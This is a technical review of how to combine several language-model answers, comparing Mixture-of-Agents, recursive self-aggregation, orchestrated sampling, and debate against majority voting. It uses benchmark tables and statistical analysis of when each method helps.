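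The score measures which replies a model judge prefers, and a preferred reply may still be wrong. The score also depends on the scoring rule. Without the length adjustment, WizardLM, one of the proposers, scored 62.3% by itself, while the full mixture scored 59.8%.

The aggregator scored much higher when it read the proposals. Qwen1.5-110B scored 43.9% alone and 61.3% when it merged the answers of six models in a two-layer version. It also did clearly better when it wrote a new reply than when it only picked one of the proposals. Good proposers were not always good aggregators. WizardLM scored 63.8% as the proposer, with Qwen merging its answers, but 52.9% when it merged the answers of all six models.

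### One good model or six different ones?

Wang and colleagues also compared six different proposers with six samples from a single model. The different models scored 61.3% and the single model scored 56.7%, so they concluded that diversity helps.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. In a setup called Self-MoA, Qwen1.5-110B merged six samples from WizardLM, the strongest of the six proposers. Self-MoA scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of all six models with the same aggregator.

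The disagreement probably comes from which single model was used. The 56.7% in the original comparison is identical to the score that the same paper lists for Qwen1.5-110B as proposer. WizardLM scored 63.8% as proposer, higher than the 61.3% for six different models, so the 2024 results were an early sign that one good proposer can beat a mixture.

Li and colleagues then used tests with right and wrong answers. They combined answers from three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in programming and one in mathematics. The tests were MMLU, MATH and CRUX, in which a model must give the input or output of short Python functions. The team tried 13 mixtures of six proposals each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

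| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the test, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Two proposals from each of the three models | 67.9 | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures on each test | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six proposals from the best model, general model merges | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Six proposals from the best model, same model merges | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

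Self-MoA beat every mixture on every test, but on MMLU its lead over the best mixture was only 0.1 points. On CRUX and MATH, all the mixtures did worse than a single answer from the specialist. On MATH, even Self-MoA barely improved on that answer. The mathematics model's short context may partly explain this, since the model could merge only three shortened solutions. The table also lacks a majority vote, which would have been the natural comparison on MMLU and MATH.

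### The trade-off between quality and diversity

Adding a different model to a team usually makes the proposals more varied, but if the model is weaker, it also lowers their average quality. To compare the two effects, Li and colleagues tested about 70 sets of proposals per benchmark, with various models and temperatures, and fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ

Here t is the accuracy after merging, q is the proposers' average accuracy, and d is the diversity of their answers, measured as an effective number of distinct responses. The team rescaled q and d to units of one standard deviation, which makes α and β comparable.

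| Benchmark | Effect of quality (α) | Effect of diversity (β) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Greater diversity improves results when quality stays the same, but higher quality improves them more on all three tests. The best results came from sets with high quality and fairly low diversity.

Mixing models still improved accuracy in a few cases. When the three tests were pooled and there was no way to choose a specialist for each question, six proposals from the programming model averaged 59.69%, and two mixtures scored 0.17 and 0.35 points higher. In another experiment, a general model first merged 30 of its own samples in small batches. Adding proposals from a different model of similar strength then raised accuracy by about two points, while adding proposals from a model five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

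However, mixing models of equal strength doesn't guarantee a gain. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B score almost the same on MMLU (66.4% and 66.2%). Merging three proposals from each gave 70.7%, better than merging six from Qwen (69.0%) but worse than merging six from Llama (71.3%).

More recent work finds somewhat larger benefits. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared samples from the best single model with a mixture of six models whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 86.5%. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the mixture, and mixing gained 2.7 points on average. The paper describes the benefit as supported in this one setting but not established. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that teams that vote or debate instead of merging answers beat the best single model by up to 14.3 points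 on a test of formal logic.

Whether a varied team does better than a single model also depends on how the final answer is selected. Suppose one model's samples are right 70% of the time on average and include a right answer for 80% of questions, while a mixed team's are right only 60% of the time but include a right answer for 90%. If the selector picks at random, the single model does better, 70% to 60%. If it always finds a right answer when there is one, the team does better, 90% to 80%. A selector halfway between the two would get 75% from either, so the team does better only if the selector is more accurate than that. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind and argues that it can reconcile the conflicting results on diversity.

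In that paper's experiments, having a judge pick one answer worked far better than merging answers in the style of Mixture-of-Agents. The merged answers lost to a single-model baseline more than 80% of the time. This contradicts the 2024 finding that merging beats picking, so it isn't safe to assume that either method will work better for a new set of models.

### Merging again and again

A single merge can use only as many candidates as the aggregator can read at once. Recursive Self-Aggregation, or RSA, gets around this limit by merging small random subsets over several rounds. Venkatraman and colleagues took the idea from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of solutions and repeatedly recombine them. The method's three settings are the population size N, the number of solutions per merge K, and the number of steps T.

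1. The model writes N independent solutions. This is step 1.
2. The software draws N random subsets of K solutions each. A solution can appear in several subsets or in none.
3. For each subset, the model reads the question and the K solutions and writes an improved one. The N new solutions replace the old population.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there have been T populations in total.
5. The final answer is a random member of the last population, or the winner of a vote among its members.

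Suppose the task is to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. 9! = 2⁷ × 3⁴ × 5 × 7, and no multiple of 2 or 5 ends in 1, so these divisors can have only 3 and 7 as prime factors. They are 1, 21 and 81, which add up to 103. The question comes from the RSA paper, but the run below is invented, with N = 4, K = 2 and T = 3.

| Step | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C | Solution D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
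| 1 | 22 (misses 81) | 22 (misses 81) | 82 (misses 21) | **103** |
| 2 | from A and B: 22 | from A and C: **103** | from B and D: **103** | from C and D: 82 |
| 3 | from A and B: **103** | from B and C: **103** | from C and D: **103** | from A and D: 22 |

In step 2, solutions A and B share a mistake, so merging them doesn't help. Merging A and C combines 21 from one with 81 from the other. Merging B and D gives the right answer because the model selects D as correct, but merging C and D gives a wrong answer. The share of correct solutions rises from one in four to three in four over 12 model calls. A vote on the first four answers would have produced 22.

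In the paper's real example with this question, a small Qwen model received four solutions, only one of which included the fact that even divisors can't end in 1. The merged solution used that shortcut, then listed the remaining divisors in a table that wasn't in any of the four.

### What RSA gained

The most prominent result is on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Gemini 3 Flash scored 37.8% on the public evaluation set by itself and 59.3% with RSA (N = 16, K = 4, T = 10). This beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's more compute-intensive system, at about a tenth of the cost. RSA still used around 160 calls per puzzle, compared with one call for a single answer. Google doesn't reveal the model's full reasoning, so the merges worked from summaries.

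Venkatraman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Voting and RSA each generated 160 solutions per question.

| Method | AIME-25 | HMMT-25 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Self-refinement, ten steps | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote of 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | not applicable | 48.2 |
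| One merge of four solutions | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| RSA | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

RSA beat voting on both mathematics contests, by about 5 and 13 points, although each has only 30 problems. Voting was slightly ahead on SuperGPQA, which is multiple choice. The RSA scores come from picking a random member of the final population, so they don't benefit from a vote at the end. However, the comparison matches only the number of solutions written. In RSA, the model also has to read four earlier solutions in 144 of the 160 calls, while in voting it reads none.

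The three settings do different jobs:

- **K, the size of each merge,** controls how fast good solutions spread. Going from one to two gave the largest gain, and there was little benefit above three on most tasks.
- **T, the number of steps,** gives them time to spread. More steps helped on nearly every test, though one set of puzzles got worse after step 5.
- **N, the population size,** determines how likely the population is to contain a right answer at all. Increasing it helped at first, but the largest populations did slightly worse on some tasks.

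Over successive steps, the average accuracy of the population approaches pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one member is right. On the mathematics tests, pass@N stayed fairly stable, which suggests that most of the gain in accuracy came from spreading right answers the population already had, rather than from building right answers out of wrong ones. On programming problems, pass@N fell by six to eight points, so merging also lost some correct programs.

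### Training a model to merge

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at RSA, even though it is meant to make the model better at solving problems. During this training, the model sees only the question x, so prompts that also contain solutions to merge are unfamiliar to it.

In aggregation-aware training, half of the examples give the model the question x together with a set S of four solutions that an untrained copy of the model wrote earlier. The model earns the reward if its final answer is correct. Ordinary training improves solutions τ drawn from p(τ | x), while these examples improve solutions drawn from p(τ | x, S).

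Venkatraman and colleagues tested both kinds of training on Qwen3-4B, with about 16,000 mathematics problems and 12,000 puzzles. After ordinary training, RSA did worse than it did with the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. Aggregation-aware training beat ordinary training on all five and clearly beat the untrained model on all but AIME-25. Performance on programming improved a lot even though the training data contained no programming problems, so the model may have learned something general about using other solutions. The experiment covered only one small model.

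### When a larger pool makes things worse

A larger population can lower the final accuracy, even though it should contain more right answers. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) ran RSA with the open model GPT-OSS-20B on 131 programming problems. Raising the population size N from 8 to 128 used about 16 times as much compute and lowered the final accuracy by six points.

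In one example, the task called for a complete Python program, but the model sometimes tried to call an outside tool to test its code, which the benchmark doesn't allow. With N = 128, these invalid responses grew from 5.8% of the first population to 40% of the last, because the model imitated them when it merged answers. With N = 8, they stayed rare. This may be partly because small populations often start with no invalid responses. At a rate of 5.8%, eight samples contain none about 62% of the time, while 128 samples almost always contain several.

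To fix this, the team removes weak candidates before each merge, using a scoring method called SCORPIO. The software shuffles the candidates into random groups of four, and the model scores the candidates in each group in a single call. After several shuffles, the software averages each candidate's scores and keeps the top half of the population for the next merge. With this pruning, larger populations raised accuracy again. On the example problem, invalid responses almost disappeared and accuracy rose from 40% to 87%.

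The model is judging its own work here, and more judging helps only up to a point. Let p be the chance that a wrong solution scores at least as high as a right one. This error rate splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The error in a model's judgements can be split into squared bias, which comes from making the same mistake every time, and variance, which comes from inconsistency between repeated judgements. Averaging more scores mostly reduces the variance. If the model prefers the wrong solution in 30% of comparisons, averaging will usually correct it, but if it does so in 70%, averaging makes the error more certain, as does voting.

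Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the ranking error when compute is plentiful. When they used SCORPIO only to pick the best of 128 candidates, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, also levelled off about nine points below pass@8 when choosing among eight attempts at command-line tasks.

### Letting a model decide what to do next

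RSA spends the same amount on every question, however easy. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, let a model direct the process instead. This orchestrator never solves the problem itself. It reads the results so far and chooses among three actions, which fresh copies of the same model carry out:

- **Discover:** a worker solves the problem from scratch, using an approach that the orchestrator suggests.
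- **Compare:** a worker reads several candidates and writes a new solution.
- **Accept:** the orchestrator proposes a final answer, and a checker tries to refute it. If the checker finds a fault, its own answer joins the candidates and the work continues.

The orchestrator has a budget of 20 worker calls, which resets after each successful challenge, and it can propose an answer at most five times. The table gives results on 50 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. All methods except the single answer cost about the same in dollars.

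| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote | 44.7 | 49.3 | 65.3 |
| Model picks the best sample | 37.3 | 53.3 | 74.7 |
| One merge of all samples | 60.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 |
| ODSA | 60.7 | 50.0 | 75.3 |

ODSA was the most consistent method, but its lead over a single merge was small. Over these questions and 50 programming problems, it gained an average of 9.0 points on a single answer, compared with 7.4 for one merge. With 50 problems, each one is worth two points. (Gemma's low score for picking the best sample is mostly a formatting failure, because the software took the first number in a prose reply as the choice.)

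When at least one candidate was right, ODSA returned a right answer 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 73% to 75% for the single merge. Meng and Zhang credit ODSA's gains to this better use of candidates. However, dividing each method's accuracy by this rate shows that ODSA's candidates included a right answer less often with all three models. With GPT-OSS, they included one for about 62% of questions, compared with 72% for the single merge. The orchestrator's suggestions may have lowered accuracy, since GPT-OSS scored 7.3 points higher when workers chose their own approach.

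### Using the reasoning behind the votes

Two methods from 2026 sample answers independently, as in a vote, but use the reasoning as well as the answers. One of them, *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), breaks each chain of thought into steps and merges equivalent steps from different chains into one graph. A starting fact gets a weight equal to the share of chains that contain it. A later step's weight is the share of chains that contain it multiplied by the average weight of the facts or steps it rests on. If several routes lead to a step, the method uses the best-supported one. For example, a step that appears in 8 of 12 chains and whose premises have an average weight of 0.5 gets a weight of 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The method selects the answer with the highest weight.

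Over seven benchmarks, this method scored 69.4%, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary vote on the same chains, but it used 4.1 times as many tokens. The gain was larger on the roughly 5% of questions where the vote was tied. The method got 49.4% of these right, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers. The graph may be more useful to a person checking the answer. In one study, 18 students found the key steps about as accurately with the graph as with the raw chains, but took a median of 3.4 minutes instead of 5.1. However, a step that many chains share can still be wrong.

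In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) let votes move between groups of samples. They drew 128 samples per question from a very small Qwen model and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. A group whose members agree keeps most of its vote, while a divided group passes much of its vote to groups with similar reasoning, which may pass it on.

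In one case, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten reached their answer through unrelated reasoning, while the six used very similar reasoning. The method shifted enough of the vote to the right answer for it to win, 8.9 to 7.1. It fails when the model is more consistent about a wrong answer than about the right one.

On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, delegation scored 42.2% and a majority vote among the 16 groups scored 40.7%. Every tie in the vote counted as wrong, so part of delegation's 1.5-point gain may come from breaking ties. A direct vote among all 128 samples would have been a better test.

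## Does debate beat voting when both may use the same compute?

Debate usually doesn't beat voting when both get similar budgets, and voting tends to do as well or slightly better. The main result in favour of debate is a lead of 1.3 points on 1,000 questions, which could easily be chance. But researchers measure compute in different units, and technical details, such as how the software extracts the answer from a response, have been enough to reverse the result.

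### Copies of one model

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) directly compared debate with voting, using 23 open models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In each debate, three copies of one model answered and then revised their answers twice, for a total of nine responses. The control was a majority vote of nine independent responses from the same model. The table shows average accuracy over all the models, with 100 questions per task.

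| Task | Single agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate gained three to seven points over a single agent wherever there was room to improve, but voting gained about as much. The only significant difference between the two methods was on CommonsenseQA, where voting scored higher. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, not counting the debaters' input.

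Choi and colleagues found that debate did worse than voting on average across seven benchmarks, even though it used more compute. Both methods used five copies of a model. The vote counted only the five first answers, while a debate with two rounds of discussion added ten revisions.

| Model | Single agent | Best debate | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

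The debate column shows the highest average among nine variants, which also favours debate. Longer debates did worse. When all the Qwen agents read one another's responses, the average fell from 73.8% with two rounds to 70.5% with five.

However, the results differ by task. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead comes from arithmetic (99% to 76%) and school mathematics (94.0% to 88.7%). On the other five benchmarks, all multiple choice, the same debate averages 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, voting is ahead on those five as well, by about 1.4 points. The case for voting is therefore strongest in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

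Choi and colleagues also tested two stronger models on a few benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate scored 94.0%, and the two tied on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likely continuation of a text. With three GPT-4 agents, voting led by one point on arithmetic, while debate led by 0.7 points on CommonsenseQA.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher verdict in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They compared five debate methods with single-agent baselines on nine benchmarks, using four models and a budget of about six calls per question. None of the five methods significantly beat a single chain-of-thought answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, voting beat the basic form of debate on six of the seven benchmarks where voting is possible,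 for example by 82.1% to 74.7% on MMLU. Debate won on the seventh, MATH, by 75.4% to 74.0%.

A difference in the prompts probably explains much of the gap on MMLU. Asking GPT-4o-mini to think step by step raised the accuracy of its single answer from 65.3% to 80.7%. The voting agents got this instruction, but the agents in the basic debate didn't. Debate without the instruction still scored more than nine points above the single uninstructed answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding the instruction improved debate further. Their results show that a better prompt can raise accuracy more than debate does, without extra calls.

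### Mixed teams

Debate might help more when the agents are different models, as in ReConcile. To test this, Zhang and colleagues chose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for each agent response. Across the nine benchmarks, the basic debate averaged 76.7% with this mixture, 74.3% with GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% with Llama alone.

They conclude that mixing models improves debate, and these figures support that. But their main single-agent baseline, 72.5%, is the average of the two models' chain-of-thought scores. GPT-4o-mini alone averages 77.0% with chain-of-thought on the same benchmarks, so the mixed debate did no better than a single chain-of-thought answer from the better model. They also didn't compare the debate with a vote between the two models.

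Ferreira and colleagues included such a vote. They formed 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated as before, and in the control each member gave three independent answers, all nine of which counted as votes. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. The difference of 1.04 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.61, and a second set of questions gave a difference of 0.93 points.

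Debate corrected many mistakes. When the majority was wrong after the first round, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. Across the experiments, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one about twice as often as the reverse. But extra votes also correct mistakes, and here they did so slightly better. In 19 combinations of team and task, a mixed team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points after a debate. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting. Most of the benefit of a mixed team therefore seems to come from having different models, whether or not they debate.

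In teams of three strong models, however, debate beat voting by a small but significant 0.44 points. Five-agent debates using four different models did as well overall as voting over 15 answers, and one version won on MMLU by 2.8 points. That MMLU win was the only significant one for debate among 20 comparisons by team type and task, so it may be due to chance.

Giving each copy of a model a different role is an easier way to vary a team. Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer for questions on professional medicine, and the best debate beat the vote by 84.2% to 82.4%. On school mathematics, a similar team lost to the vote, 89.0% to 93.7%. Ferreira and colleagues used stranger roles, including a Zen master who speaks only in koans. These roles lowered debate's accuracy from 91.2% to 88.5% on school mathematics and from 78.3% to 73.9% on CommonsenseQA.

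Playing a role at all seems to have hurt performance, at least for small models and for roles that have nothing to do with the task. Teams with three nearly identical roles did even worse than teams with very different ones, scoring 7.3 points below an ordinary debate on CommonsenseQA, so trouble following the arguments of very different characters doesn't seem to explain the result.

### One reasoning budget, divided among agents

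In the experiments above, every agent could write a response of normal length. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead caps thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before its final answer. A single agent could use all of the allowed tokens, while a team had to share them. The multi-hop questions come from the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue.

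In Tran and Kiela's version of debate, two agents answer, each criticises and corrects the other's answer, and a judge picks one of the results. The agents share only their answers, not their reasoning, so they exchange less information than in the debates described earlier. Tran and Kiela didn't test a majority vote. In the closest method they tested, several agents answer independently and a judge picks the best answer. The table shows average accuracy over both benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

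| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a budget of 500 tokens or more, a single agent did at least as well on average as two agents that debated and shared the same budget. Debate beat independent answers at every budget except the largest. This doesn't show that debate would beat a vote, because the judge may have chosen badly, and splitting a small budget several ways leaves each agent very few tokens to reason with.

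The eight-point lead for debate at the lowest cap comes mostly from the Gemini models. Google's thinking budget is only a guideline that the model can exceed. On FRAMES with a cap of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% as a single agent using 84 thinking tokens and 64.9% in a debate using 317, by Google's count. Over both benchmarks, debate led by about 14 points with the two Gemini models but by only about two with the two open models, where the cap was strict.

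Google's count of thinking tokens is unreliable. On MuSiQue with a cap of 10,000, it averaged 1,687 for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. Tran and Kiela therefore compare the methods by the token budget they requested. This favours debate at high caps. On FRAMES, with the same cap, Qwen used about 1,300 thinking tokens alone and 4,100 in a debate, yet debate scored lower (24.0% against 26.3%).

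One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better with debate on MuSiQue at every budget, scoring 47.0% to 41.9% with a cap of 5,000. Prompting a single agent to weigh several interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which removed much of debate's advantage.

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. Since the messages derive from the context, they can't contain more information about the answer:

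I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells us about another. An ideal reader of C would therefore make no more mistakes than an ideal reader of M. But real models miss information in long or confusing contexts, so a short message can be more useful to them than the full text.

An experiment with damaged reasoning supports this qualification. It compared a single Qwen agent with a team that solves a question in steps, one agent after another. When the researchers replaced 30% of the reasoning with random tokens, the single agent scored 24.3% and the team 21.7%. At 70%, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. This team didn't debate, so the result only suggests when a discussion might help.

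### A result in favour of debate

Wunderlich and colleagues measured the budget as estimated running time, including the time to move the model's weights from memory to the processor. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, with budgets of up to about 20 times the estimated running time of one chain-of-thought answer. The table shows each method's highest score.

| Method | Accuracy | Best setting |
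|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 64.3 | – |
| Voting | 68.7 | 10 samples |
| Debate | 70.0 | 4 agents, 2 rounds |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 71.4 | 5 proposers, 4 layers |

The margins of error, nearly three points either way, overlap, but both methods answered the same questions, so it is better to compare them only on the D questions that exactly one of them got right. Debate's lead of 1.3 points is a net gain of 13 questions out of 1,000. Chance alone would produce a net difference with a standard deviation of about √D. The lead is significant at the usual 5% level only if 13 is more than 1.96√D, so D must be below about 44. Two methods that both sample text at random probably differ on more questions than that, so debate's lead over voting could easily be luck.

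The evidence for Mixture-of-Agents is stronger. Its 2.7-point lead over voting would be statistically significant if the two methods differ on fewer than about 190 questions, which is plausible. Voting also stopped improving at around ten samples, while Mixture-of-Agents kept improving up to the largest budget. Its proposers were all copies of one model, so this gain didn't depend on mixing models.

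The choice of settings somewhat favours the multi-agent methods. The researchers tried about a dozen combinations of agents and rounds for debate but only a few sample sizes for voting, which gave debate more chances of a lucky high score. However, they point out that similar patterns appeared with neighbouring settings, on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. They recommend voting when the compute budget is no more than about three times what a single answer uses.

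Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the proposers. When five 8-billion-parameter models wrote the proposals and the 70-billion-parameter model merged them, accuracy was 52.9%, more than 11 points below the larger model's single answer. With the roles reversed, accuracy was 69.6%. The weak proposals apparently misled the larger model.

Extra compute helped most on hard questions. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the model got them right in 20 tries. With 15 to 20 times the compute of a single answer, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions, from 53.0% to 61.5% on medium ones and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. These figures are averages over all the methods, so they don't show that debate in particular suits hard questions.

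### Why the results differ

Three of the studies used MMLU-Pro, and they don't agree on the winner:

| Study | Model | Unit of budget | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Model calls | 66.3 | 62.8 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Estimated running time | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Average of 23 small models | Responses | 62.8 | 60.8 |

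How compute is measured explains some of this. Models can read many tokens at once but write them one at a time, so reading takes much less time per token. The extra text that debaters read therefore adds fairly little running time, and it doesn't count at all if the budget includes only calls or responses.

The balance between agents and rounds also matters. Wunderlich and colleagues got their best debate results with two rounds, and found that adding agents improved accuracy more reliably than adding rounds. Ferreira and colleagues used three rounds, but their own test with ten mixed teams suggests that the third added little. Accuracy rose from 84.6% after the first round to 87.2% after the second and 87.4% after the third. A two-round debate would have used a third less compute and might have done better against a vote given the same compute.

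Difficulty alone doesn't seem to decide whether debate beats voting. Debate can't show much benefit on tests that a model has nearly mastered, but it also didn't beat voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that was the hardest test Ferreira and colleagues used. Debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

Debate might suit stronger models better. Teams of strong models were the only three-model teams that did significantly better with debate than with voting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with it on MuSiQue, but GPT-4 gained almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the strongest model in these debate comparisons and dates from 2025, so the comparisons are weak evidence about today's best models. Tran and Kiela also tried the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but only with the team that works in steps, which scored 48.9%, compared with 49.1% for a single agent.

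### Mistakes that can change the winner

A program usually has to extract the final answer from a long response, and it can make mistakes. Choi and colleagues told each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. They then scored the same kind of debate with the extraction rules from earlier work by Du and colleagues. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics.

| Extraction method | Single agent | Debate | Voting |
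|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| Earlier rules | 66.2 | 75.3 | 67.0 |

Debate appears to beat voting by more than eight points with the earlier rules but loses by more than five with the fixed format. This may be because debating agents copy one another's way of writing answers, which may make the answers easier for the program to find. Choi and colleagues suspect that errors in finding answers account for part of the gains in earlier debate papers.

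Length limits can distort the comparison in either direction. A debate's transcript grows each round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per response. In some debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, the transcript nearly filled the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once. The agents then had no room to answer, and the software scored their empty responses as wrong. Debate at first appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points when the researchers repeated the affected runs with larger windows.

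On GPQA Diamond, a different limit hurt voting. A software error capped the reasoning of eight models at 4,096 tokens instead of 40,960. Many independent answers stopped in the middle of a derivation, while debaters could finish sooner by building on what others had written. Debate seemed to have a 3.2-point lead over voting, but the lead disappeared with the correct cap.

Some problems of this kind may remain. On MMLU-Pro, a vote of nine answers from Qwen3.5-9B scored 61%, while the same model scored 72% as a single agent. A vote can do worse than a single answer, but a drop this large is suspicious.

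### Summaries and biographies

These comparisons mostly involve questions with one right answer. Choi and colleagues also had agents debate summaries of 30 news articles, and scored the summaries by their overlap in wording with reference summaries. The best single agent scored 27.6 and 18.7 on two measures of overlap, and the best agent after three rounds of debate scored 28.3 and 18.5. The sample is small and overlap in wording is a crude measure of quality, but there is no sign of a substantial benefit from debate.

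Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists. Three other models judged each claim against a reference article. Of the claims the judges could check, 54.6% were correct for single agents, 55.6% after debate and 64.6% in a pool of nine independent biographies.

The last figure favors independent writing, but it isn't equivalent to a vote, because the researchers pooled the claims from all nine biographies and calculated the share that was correct, without choosing or writing a single best biography. A user would still need a way to merge the drafts. Part of the gain over a single agent also comes from eight models whose single biography was unusually poor, since one poor biography matters less in a pool of nine.

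## Why does discussion often add so little accuracy?

Agents in a debate correct many mistakes by reading one another's reasoning, but a vote without discussion usually does about as well with similar compute. One likely reason is that an agent learns little, on average, from the answers of equally good peers. Another is that agents who have read one another's reasoning tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the final vote less useful.

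### Beliefs as counts

The first reason comes from the counting model of Choi and colleagues. In this model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer, picks an answer with probability proportional to its count, and adds one to an answer's count each time it reads that answer. A small example shows why this leaves average accuracy unchanged.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and every agent starts with a count of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one, so its chance of being right is 3/5, or 0.6. An agent then reads the answers of five peers, each right with probability 0.6, and adds them to its counts. (In the paper's version, the agent's own last answer is one of the five.) On average three of the five are right, so the agent's expected belief in the right answer stays at (3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

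Single rounds can still go well or badly:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |

The same thing happens with any starting counts. If the counts add up to S, the agent's belief in the right answer is p, and it reads n answers that are each right with probability p, the expected new belief is (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p, which is the martingale result. In a single debate, the belief can drift far from 0.6 and stay there, because early answers influence later ones, but the average over many debates stays at 0.6.

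The theorem requires that the peers an agent reads have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as the agent. This condition holds when the agents are identical and all read one another. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own earlier answers, so in this model self-refinement adds nothing on average either. The condition can fail when agents are connected in a ring, because neighbours read different answers and their beliefs diverge. In a fully connected team of different models, weak agents improve and strong ones get worse, but the team's average stays the same if all the agents start with equal total counts.

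A rational agent's beliefs are also a martingale, because the agent can't predict from its present beliefs which way new evidence will move them. *Martingale Score (2025)* therefore uses this property as a test of rationality. But informative evidence should, on average, raise a rational agent's belief in the true answer. Peers' answers don't do this in the counting model, because they come from the same distribution as the agent's own.

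### What counting leaves out

Agents in this model count their peers' answers without judging the arguments for them. If one peer spots an arithmetic slip and four others repeat it, the correction counts as only one answer in five. *Learning from Self-Debate (2026)* adds a term for the agent's own criticism of what it reads. If that criticism moves belief towards the right answer, expected accuracy rises from round to round. Zhu and colleagues showed that stated confidence can have the same effect if it is higher for right answers. The theorem also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate (2026)* argues that it doesn't apply to creative writing.

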